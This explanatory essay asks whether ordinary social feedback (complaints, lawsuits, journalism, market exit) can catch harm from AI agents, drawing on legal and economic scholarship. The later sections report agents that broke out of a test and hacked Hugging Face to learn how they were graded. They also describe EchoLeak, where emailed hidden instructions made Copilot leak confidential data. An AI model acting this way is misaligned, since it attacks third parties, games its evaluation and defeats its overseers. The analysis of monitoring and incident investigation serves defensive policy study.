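# Whether ordinary social feedback can detect harm from highly capable AI agents

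## How a harm gets noticed, traced and corrected

Social feedback is the process by which harm becomes known outside the organisation that caused it and leads to correction. Its main channels are consumer complaints, litigation, journalism and market exit, which means customers leaving. People find out that a technology is doing harm more often because those affected use these channels than because someone inspects every use of it.

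People disagree about whether ordinary social feedback can catch harm done by AI agents, and the agent incidents of 2026 have made that disagreement a practical one. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner, with little human direction. A chatbot gives its answer to the person who asked, who can read it and discard it, whereas an agent can send the email or place the order itself, and the people affected may never have chosen to use it. Some people expect ordinary correction to cope with this, some think outsiders must first get information that only the AI companies hold, and some expect correction to fail for the gravest harms.

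In an invented example, a small company that sells listings in an online trade directory uses an agent to collect overdue payments from its customers. The agent finds an old spreadsheet of business contacts, treats everyone on it as a customer with an unpaid bill, and emails a $12 invoice to each of a thousand strangers who owe the company nothing. The directory company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer is a different company, which trained the AI model inside the agent. The thousand recipients are third parties, people the agent affects who are not its developer, deployer or user.

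To correct this harm, somebody has to notice that the invoice is false, trace it to the directory company and its agent, and then complain, sue or contact a newspaper. The company then has to return the money and stop the agent from doing the same thing again. The process could fail early. Most recipients would delete the email, and a few hundred would pay because $12 is small enough for a small business to pay without checking. Perhaps a dozen would look closely, and most of those would be too busy running a business to pursue it.

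The four channels fail at different points. A complaint requires a victim who notices the harm. A lawsuit requires a defendant the victim can name and, in practice, a loss large enough to justify the trouble. A journalist needs a story that documents or witnesses will support, and one stray invoice looks like a clerical error until somebody finds the other 999. Market exit requires a customer who has an alternative to switch to, and the recipients were never customers.

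### Noticing and tracing

The best-known account of how injuries turn into legal disputes is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980). The three American scholars of law and society objected that their field had started with appeal courts and worked backwards, when most of what decides a court's caseload happens before anyone sees a lawyer. They split that earlier period into three steps, which they called naming, blaming and claiming. In *Naming, blaming, claiming*, an interview with the three scholars forty years later, Hammerslev describes the framework as still highly relevant.

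Naming is the moment when a person tells themselves that an experience has injured them. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some people have cancer from the radiation, and some of them do not know it. Until they find out, they cannot dispute the harm, however strong their case would be. People who seem to tolerate a harm may not have perceived it, and those who caused it may have helped keep them unaware by managing what they learn. Naming can also come very late. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation for years took it for granted that they would end up short of breath. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

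Detection is slightly broader than naming. Someone detects a harm when they realise that a harmful event has happened, even if they don't know its source. They need not be the victim. For example, a bank's fraud team could detect the false invoices before any recipient did.

Unnoticed harm is also very hard to count. In another of the article's hypothetical cases, scientists know that 30 per cent of people exposed to a given dose of radiation will develop cancer, and a survey finds that only 10 per cent of an exposed group know they are ill, so two thirds of the sick are unaware of it. The calculation works only because the 30 per cent figure doesn't come from the victims' own reports. For a new kind of harm, there may be no such figure. If a consumer agency receives four complaints about AI invoices in a year, it can't tell from that number whether false invoices are rare or nearly everyone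 who receives one pays it. Records can sometimes provide the missing information. Felstiner and colleagues point out that a researcher could identify the house buyers injured by unfair loan contracts by reading the loan documents. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the log of what it did, which the deployer or the developer usually holds.

Blaming comes next. A person who has named an injury has a grievance once they decide that somebody else is at fault and that something might be done about it. A complaint about the weather is not a grievance, because nobody is responsible for the weather. The shipyard worker reaches this point when he holds his employer, or the maker of the insulation, responsible for the damage to his lungs.

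Blame in this sense is a state of mind, and it can be directed at the wrong target. Attribution is harder because it requires establishing which system, and which person or company behind it, caused a harm. Someone who receives the $12 invoice might blame a human fraudster using the directory's name, the directory's accounts clerk, or themselves for forgetting an order. Felstiner and colleagues, drawing on psychological research, report that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. People speak up more readily when they can blame somebody else, particularly somebody who seems to have acted on purpose. When an agent misreads a spreadsheet, there is no such person to blame, so its victims will probably let the matter go more often than victims of an obvious swindle who lose the same amount.

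### Speaking up or leaving

In the last of the three steps, claiming, the person with a grievance asks whoever they hold responsible for a remedy. If the other side refuses, offers only part of what the person asked for, or stalls until the delay feels like a refusal, the claim becomes a dispute. Only a small fraction of injuries get that far. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most of the others drop out at the early stages, because people do not see the injury, or see it and blame nobody, or complain to their families and never to the company. Kritzer, who built on their work, likewise describes a lawsuit as developing through a series of stages with barriers between them.

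Even people who reach a lawyer often drop their complaint. The article cites a 1979 study of consumer cases by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay. The sums were mostly small, and lawyers typically persuaded the client that the grievance was not serious, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. A lawyer would be very unlikely to pursue a $12 invoice. The recipients who paid it may have lost several thousand dollars in total, but this is diffuse harm, spread over so many people that each loses too little to act alone.

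People can also push back against an organisation by leaving it. The economist Albert Hirschman, whose work Felstiner and colleagues list among their influences, compared leaving with complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He assumed that every organisation slips from time to time, and asked what corrects it. One answer is exit, in which customers leave, revenue falls, and managers look for the reason. The other is voice, which is any attempt to change the organisation instead of leaving it, such as complaining, protesting or suing. People who are loyal to a firm or a country put off leaving and have more reason to speak up in the meantime.

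Exit is easy for the customer, who doesn't have to argue with anyone, but it gives the firm little information. A manager who sees sales fall by 5 per cent knows that something is wrong but has to guess what. Hirschman added that recovery depends on a mixture of alert customers, who warn the firm by leaving, and inert ones, who keep it funded while it responds. If every customer left at the first lapse, the firm would fail before it could fix anything, and if no customer noticed, it would never learn of the problem.

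Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the most, moved to the roads. Public money covered the railway's losses, so losing these customers did not put enough pressure on it to improve.

The false invoices expose a gap in this scheme. Hirschman's customers and members can withdraw their business or membership, but the thousand recipients have nothing to withdraw. The directory company, which pays for the agent, could leave, but for now it is collecting money it did not expect. If it ever changes supplier, it will probably be because the agent annoyed the company itself. Sales figures can give a developer a good idea of whether its customers are content, but they are a poor guide to how the product affects strangers,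 unless customers care about those strangers or fear being held responsible for what happens to them. Detecting harm to third parties therefore depends almost entirely on voice, which, unlike exit, requires someone to notice the harm and trace its source.

A successful claim may compensate the person harmed without correcting the fault. Felstiner and colleagues observe that some people hurt by a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award money for unintended injuries, so a person who wanted safety receives a payment instead. Similarly, the directory company could apologise and refund every recipient who writes in, but leave the agent running on the same spreadsheet. The number of settled claims therefore doesn't measure how many faults were corrected.

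### Who keeps watch

Besides victims, government inspectors could look for harm. Political scientists have argued for decades about when inspections are worthwhile, mostly in studies of the United States Congress, which gives large powers to agencies whose work it can barely follow. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the usual terms when it distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms".

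In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the article describe this as centralised, active, direct and costly, and give as examples reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf, and responds when one of them reports a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient, and that a Congress which seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight.

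Complaints, lawsuits and newspaper stories are all fire alarms in this sense. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that somebody has to install the alarms, by giving citizens rights to information, a place to complain and a body with a duty to answer.

Ten years later, McCubbins returned to the idea with another political scientist, Arthur Lupia. Their paper, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), begins with three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, but the time and effort this takes cancel much of the benefit of delegating the work. She can ask the agency, which probably knows the answer but may be reluctant to share it. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable outsider, which takes little effort, but the outsider may mislead her for their own reasons. A regulator overseeing the directory company has the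 same options. It can audit the agent, ask the company, or wait for recipients to write in, though some of the letters may come from a rival directory.

Lupia and McCubbins argue that whether such an outsider is worth listening to depends on motive. Anyone who communicates can lie, so the listener needs to know whether this person has a reason to. They also distinguish learning from knowledge, since a person can learn by revising their beliefs after some event without becoming certain. Ten letters alleging false invoices don't prove the allegation on their own, but they should make a regulator more suspicious if such letters are more likely to arrive when the invoices really are false.

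The article ends optimistically about Congress, because Congress has many ways to get people to tell it the truth. But in the article's model, delegation becomes abdication when the agent (here, an official who acts for somebody else) has so much hidden knowledge that the overseer cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones. Powers to reward and punish are then useless, because the overseer does not know which to use. Fire-alarm oversight also requires somebody close to the agent who can recognise harm. The people closest to the directory company's agent are the company's own staff, who are not monitoring it, and a thousand strangers who each see one email.

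### Multiplying the chances and adding the delays

Some simple arithmetic shows how the stages combine. It is an accounting device and not an empirical model, and every number in it is invented. The chance that a harm ends in correction is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(correction) = P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(acted on | traced) × P(corrected | acted on)

The bar in P(traced | noticed) means "given", so this is the chance that somebody traces the harm to its source given that somebody has noticed it. Suppose first that every stage works nine times in ten, and then that tracing works only one time in twenty.

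| | Noticed | Traced | Acted on | Corrected | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |
| Tracing weak | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| Tracing weak, all else perfect | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Tracing weak but twice as good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.3% |

The overall chance of correcting a harm is the product of the chances of success at each of the four stages, so it cannot exceed the chance at the weakest stage, which here is tracing. Perfecting the other three stages raises the overall chance only from 3.6 to 5 per cent. Doubling the chance of successful tracing raises it to about 7 per cent, even though tracing would still fail nine times in ten.

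Felstiner and colleagues had a similar worry about the legal reforms of their day. Small claims courts and waived court fees help people who already have a dispute. If inequality has most of its effect earlier, on who notices an injury and who thinks of blaming anyone, then easier access to courts gives a further advantage to people who had already got through those stages.

The multiplication treats the four chances as fixed, but success at the end of the process can improve the chances at the beginning. The same article describes a woman in Chicago who explained on television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the TV station with similar stories. One documented case had changed what other people were prepared to call an injury, and bringing about such changes is a large part of what journalism contributes.

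The formula also describes a harmful event as a whole, and an event with many victims gives many people a chance to notice. If each of the thousand recipients independently has a 1 in 200 chance of spotting and reporting the false invoice, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Ordinary feedback therefore works well when one report is enough. If the consumer agency opens a file only after ten reports about the same sender, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, because the expected number of reports is five. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anyone collects the reports and sees that they are connected. Independence is also a generous assumption, because an invoice convincing enough to fool one bookkeeper will tend to fool others.

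Time needs a separate sum. If harm continues at a steady rate until somebody stops it, then

harm before correction = rate of harm × (delay in noticing + delay in tracing + delay in acting + delay in correcting)

Detection lag is the time between a harmful act and when someone able to respond first learns of it. The lag continues if the recipient of a harmful email notices the harm but deletes the email without telling anyone who can respond.

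Suppose the directory company's agent now finds a new list every day and sends another thousand invoices, and recipients pay 300 of them, for a total of $3,600 a day. If a complaint takes 20 days to reach someone who can respond, tracing the sender takes 40, the agency takes 30 to act and the company takes 10 to fix the fault, recipients lose $360,000 over the hundred days. Cutting the company's repair time from ten days to one would save them $32,400, while cutting the tracing from 40 days to 4 would save $129,600. If the agent sends ten thousand invoices a day and the same share of people pay, the loss rises to $3.6 million, even though every human in the process works as fast as before. Keeping the loss at $360,000 would then require completing all four stages in ten days.

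Some harm happens in a short burst. The original thousand invoices all went out within a few minutes, before any recipient had opened one, so no complaint could have arrived in time to stop that batch. Feedback can still stop later payments, return money and prevent a repeat. How much the delay matters depends on whether money can make up for the loss, as it can when the loss is $12.

AI agents make harms harder to notice, trace and correct in three ways. First, an agent can work through other people's accounts and several companies' software, so a victim may see the damage clearly without knowing who is responsible. Second, harm spread across many people can be large in total while giving no single person enough reason to complain. Third, an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times in the hours it takes one person to read a bank statement and suspect a problem.

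## The case for relying on ordinary correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for ordinary correction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions adjusted. They reject the picture of AI as a coming superintelligence, a system so capable that humans could permanently lose control of it.

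Much of the case for relying on ordinary correction is that slow adoption gives courts, regulators and customers time to react, because a technology's benefits and harms both arrive when people put it to use. A company can release a model to the whole world in a day, but a hospital or a bank needs years to rearrange its work around one. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around the production line. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss another source of delay. Products such as driverless cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before their makers can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

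Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures predate the wide use of agents. The argument can still hold if adoption speeds up overall, as long as it stays slow where mistakes would do serious harm.

### From a small harm to a general correction

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about correction can be reconstructed as a series of steps. Early harms are small and frequent, because organisations try a new system on minor jobs before important ones. Eventually one of these harms hurts someone enough to make them act. The response then extends beyond that case, because the company redesigns its product, rivals fear the same trouble, or a regulator changes the rules for all of them. The worst designs are therefore gone by the time anyone trusts agents with work that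 lives depend on.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, which would lead to its "immediate shutdown and redesign". The paper argues that this correction wouldn't depend on luck, because organisations normally make a system prove itself on less critical work before giving it more critical tasks.

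Narayanan and Kapoor's real-world example is the self-driving car industry. Waymo had a reputation for caution, the best safety record and the lead in the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in how these companies fared, though they admit it was not yet clear how much Tesla, which they also class as aggressive, would be hurt by its attitude to safety.

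Driverless cars are a favourable case for ordinary correction. A person hit by one knows it at once and can usually find out whose car it was, and the authorities could revoke the company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. How well ordinary correction works for agents depends largely on which of the two they resemble.

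Repetition is what gives the argument its force. In the earlier arithmetic, weak tracing left a harm with only a 3.6 per cent chance of ending in correction. If a hundred similar harms occur, and each has that chance independently of the others, the chance that at least one leads to a correction is

1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

If the fix then applies to every agent of the same kind, one success is enough, and on average it would come at about the 28th harm. That may be acceptable when each harm costs a few hundred people $12, but much less so when a hospital loses its records each time. If ten companies each have to learn from their own failures, the expected number of harms rises to about 280. The calculation also assumes that each new harm gives an independent chance to trace the source. If tracing fails for the same reason every time, for instance because only the developer has the logs,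 outsiders may learn no more from a hundred harms than from one.

### The objection to rules written in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lawmakers could do better by acting before anyone is hurt, because lawmakers would probably target the wrong harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they point out that AI companions and the delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Many people had warned that AI would soon manipulate elections, but that had not happened. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 described what 2026 would look like. He was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he conceded in a discussion with one of them.

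Testing before release can also miss faults that appear in real use, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two examples. The developers of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in longer ones. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The sepsis tool is weaker evidence that the people harmed will notice, because a patient whose sepsis it missed would have had no reason to suspect the software. Finding the fault required someone who could compare the tool's alerts with patients' outcomes.

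Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which is, put simply, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguished four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before the harm, and liability and resilience, which come mainly after it. Like Marchant and Stevens, they think the risks of AI are too hard to establish before release for precaution to work well. They rate liability higher but note that causes can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits may discourage development. Resilience also includes preparing for harm before it occurs, for example with early warning systems. The guide adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes, which the original essay had not made clear enough.

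In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed precaution again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of AI's slow effect on jobs, but he thinks AI's dangers emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies government action to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions need an unusually strong justification because they limit what people may do in response to harms that have not occurred, and burden companies and the public instead of the few who would misuse the product. They add that these restrictions tend to rely on emergency powers that bypass ordinary lawmaking.

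The same essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy. It was possible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the leading models within months. They are open to some early measures, though, such as voluntary testing before release, which they consider a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

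They also concede in their reply that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, which limits the argument from slow adoption. Similarly, an agent that goes astray while its developer is still testing it can harm strangers before it has any customers.

### Whether the law already fits

Correcting harm after the event requires someone who can be held liable. For harm between strangers, this is handled by tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and losses that do not arise from a broken contract. Many legal scholars think tort law will fail for autonomous systems, because nobody can fully foresee what such a system will do or explain why it did it. Herbosch (2025) disagrees in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that AI largely resembles the products that courts already deal with.

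To handle causation, Herbosch would extend to AI the methods courts use in medical malpractice cases, where they often cannot be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. The traditional distinction between a manufacturing defect, where one item comes out wrong, and a design defect, where the whole product line is unsafe, is harder to apply to AI. Herbosch proposes to count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This classification matters in the United States, where a maker is generally liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while someone who challenges a design usually has to show that a safer one was reasonable.

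Herbosch still wants "targeted refinements" to the law, chiefly for very complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to people who would not bear the liability. The analysis covers existing and foreseeable AI, which Herbosch describes as good at specific tasks and without general intelligence, so it is less reassuring about far more capable agents.

Other lawyers are also confident that courts can deal with AI's opacity. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI produces. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) notes a German ruling against Google over its AI search summaries.

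Lior's example is persuasive about fault, but it depends on everyone knowing which car ran the light. The recipients of the false $12 invoices could easily convince a court that something had gone wrong but would not know whom to sue.

People also disagree about how much a victim should have to prove. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* considers the case where reasonable care cannot remove the risk to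 third parties. Negligence law could then leave the victim with the loss and give the developer little reason to change anything.

Some people extend the legal argument and say liability is a reason not to regulate. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, attributes this view to the investor Joe Lonsdale and criticises it. Marcus also wants AI companies to be liable, but thinks liability is pointless without regulation suited to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't share Lonsdale's view either, since they want lawmakers to settle who is liable for what agents do.

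### Learning by releasing

OpenAI defends a version of the same idea called iterative deployment, releasing AI systems in stages and using what happens to improve the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task about as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, over worries about malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe "is to learn from the current system". The rest of the passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, includes the aim of giving "society time to adapt to changes".

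Iterative deployment shares an assumption with Narayanan and Kapoor's idea, that each new system will be similar enough to the last for its failures to be instructive. The two differ in who makes the corrections, because under iterative deployment the developer decides when to release, collects most of the evidence and chooses what to fix. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If the evidence is meant to come from small harms, a company that waits for it to be incontrovertible will let many of those harms happen.

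OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later example of this method. According to the report, a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored access for some users. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports learning from use over relying on tests alone, but it provides no evidence about social feedback, because OpenAI was watching its own model and no outsider had to notice the failures.

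### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because their argument had led them to expect small, visible harms that provoke a strong response. The agents' behaviour became public while they were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reaction to fairly small harms was "fierce".

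They also concede that the 2025 essay paid too little attention to harm that arises while a developer is building and testing a model, before anyone adopts it. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. These concessions are substantial because slow adoption was supposed to allow time for correction, and no one had adopted the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

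The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that we should "expect—indeed, even welcome" such accidents. It cites the precedent of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell graduate student released in November 1988 to gauge the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made the worm spread out of control, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. Three hours after the release, a scientist at Berkeley was warning others of an attack. Administrators who barely knew one another worked out a defence overnight, and the shock led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates responses to attacks.

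What happened after the first night is less encouraging. The new team was officially announced five weeks later and started with four part-time workers. A wider network of response teams took until about 2005 to build, and the Foundation for American Innovation commentary acknowledges that nobody can count on having that long this time. It also notes that Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it, and found out only because OpenAI told it. The author still prefers building the capacity to respond over banning whole categories of experiment.

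### What the position asks for and what it predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor write that customers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, so companies in an unregulated industry can profit by neglecting safety. They cite American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where they say regulation stopped companies from competing this way. They are also wary of journalism as a source of evidence, because databases that collect AI incidents from news reports contain only what the news covered. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan added standards for how AI companies govern themselves to this list. They agree with much of what people who distrust ordinary correction want, but the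 two sides disagree over whether governments should also restrict the development or release of powerful models before a harm has occurred.

They also acknowledge limits to their forecasts. They describe what they see as the median outcome, leave out military AI, and do not claim to know what comes after the world they describe. They accept that a company could be large enough for its failure to do catastrophic damage before the market punished it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether it is real, but that research could find out.

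None of these papers specifies how many days a correction should take. But if the position is right, the record should show that people discover a misbehaving agent quickly compared with the time the harm takes to grow, while the damage is still easy to repair. A few slow cases would not refute this, but a pattern of agents misbehaving for weeks before anyone able to respond found out would be strong evidence against it.

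If ordinary correction works, victims should also notice many of the incidents themselves, since the argument depends on somebody being hurt enough to act. If developers discovered most incidents, or if victims learned the source only when a developer came forward, then correction has depended on the companies' honesty and on how closely they watch their own systems.

Finally, when one company's agent causes trouble, its competitors should change their practices before they have a similar failure, as airlines do after another carrier's crash. If each developer fixes only its own publicized faults, the same kind of harm will recur at one company after another, and many small failures will not make a large one less likely.

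## The case that outsiders must first be given information

People who take a middle position accept that complaints, lawsuits and journalism can correct harm, but think these will work for AI agents only once outsiders can see what an agent did and whose it was. A victim cannot sue a company they cannot name, and a company cannot learn from a competitor's failure unless it hears about it. Kapoor and Narayanan want some of the same disclosure but rely on it less. If the middle position is right, there should be many recorded cases in which people noticed harm quickly but could not find out who was responsible.

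### When lawsuits deter less than rules

The economic reasoning behind this position goes back to Steven Shavell's work on accidents. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compared liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, with regulation, which sets standards the company must meet beforehand. Which works better depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anybody would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

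The mathematics is in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). A company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

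Here q is the chance that somebody sues after the harm, and y is the value of the company's assets. The term min(h, y) is the lesser of the harm and those assets, because nobody can collect more than the company has.

Suppose, for example, that an accident would do $100,000 of harm and that its probability is 1/(1 + x), where x is the company's spending on care in thousands of dollars. The total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm, is lowest when the company spends $9,000. The probability of an accident is then 10 per cent and the total is $19,000. If victims sue only one time in 25, the company acts as if the harm were $4,000 and spends only $1,000 on care. The probability rises to 50 per cent and the total to $51,000, although the company has calculated correctly and broken no rule.

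Shavell argues that victims might not sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread over many people. He had health and environmental risks in mind, but the false $12 invoices have both features. If disclosure lets recipients find out whose agent sent the invoice, q rises, and the directory company has more reason to check its spreadsheet without a regulator telling it how. But $12 still isn't worth a lawsuit, so someone has to bring the victims together or act for them.

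Disclosure helps less when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. A small deployer could easily cause more harm than it could pay for, and Shavell notes that this is often true of large firms too. The model's developer usually has more money than the deployer, so a victim benefits from being able to trace the harm to both.

Companies normally know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours lawsuits over regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets one standard for the average risk. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little, whereas a company facing lawsuits can adjust its care to what it knows about itself. With AI agents, this knowledge is split between the developer, which can learn how its model behaves across many customers, and the deployer, which knows which accounts and files it has connected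 to the agent. Shavell also considers a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. If companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even under the threat of lawsuits. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might learn more about some risks than any single developer knows.

Lawsuits also tend to cost less to run than regulation, because inspectors check companies whether or not those companies have hurt anyone, whereas courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012) makes this argument about negligence law and concludes that courts should examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. Courts can examine an agent's conduct this closely only if somebody has kept a record of what the agent did.

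In the model, combining lawsuits with regulation is usually best. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it. But if q or y is low enough, lawsuits add nothing to regulation. The middle position in effect depends on better information raising q enough for lawsuits to matter.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

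*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to provide that information. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It presents the measures as options that need more study, and does not call for governments to impose them at once.

An agent identifier is a label attached to what an agent produces or does. It could be a watermark on a picture or a line of data at the top of a request to another company's software. The label can point to an agent card, which records who built and deployed the agent, what it is for and which tools it may use. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator receiving reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to the card and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. If the false invoices carried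 an identifier like this, a consumer agency could find the directory company from a single email.

What outsiders can learn from an identifier depends on its design. In a bank transfer, for example, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the person being paid, or both. It could also single out one agent or show only that some AI system took part. In the latter case, a recipient would know that no human wrote the invoice but not whom to complain to.

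In real-time monitoring, the deployer or a company whose service the agent uses runs automatic checks while the agent works. If the agent breaks a clear rule or does something unusually large, the monitor can pause it until its user approves, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. The checks can also combine signals from several agents, because one agent moving money quickly may be harmless while thousands doing so could crash a market. Monitoring could stop a burst of invoices that would otherwise end before anyone could complain, but only if the problem is recognisable at the time. One invoice to a stranger looks like any other, so a monitor would probably have to react to the number sent.

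Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. Investigators can use them after a harmful act to connect it to somebody's choices, and they are the only one of the three measures suited to harm that emerges slowly. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a company uses an agent to screen, interview and hire staff over several years. Any bias may become apparent only when someone compares hiring across many companies, long after the individual decisions, so the logs would have to outlast the agent.

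### Evidence an investigator needs

A log is useful only if it contains the right information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in aviation and other dangerous industries to sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular job, including the tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. In the invoice case, the old spreadsheet is a contextual factor, and treating everyone on it as a debtor is a cognitive error. If the model tends to make that mistake for other customers too, the tendency is a system factor, and only the developer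 could correct it for all of them.

The same paper shows how little outsiders can learn without internal records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to its users' email. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Nobody can tell from the public notices whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the assistant's intermediate steps and outputs, and the details of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, would also help, although it does not always reflect how the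 model reached its decision.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in a report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would identify the exact version of the model and the tools involved, and include a log with personal details removed. The company would keep the full log, a history of changes to the model, and details of what each tool did.

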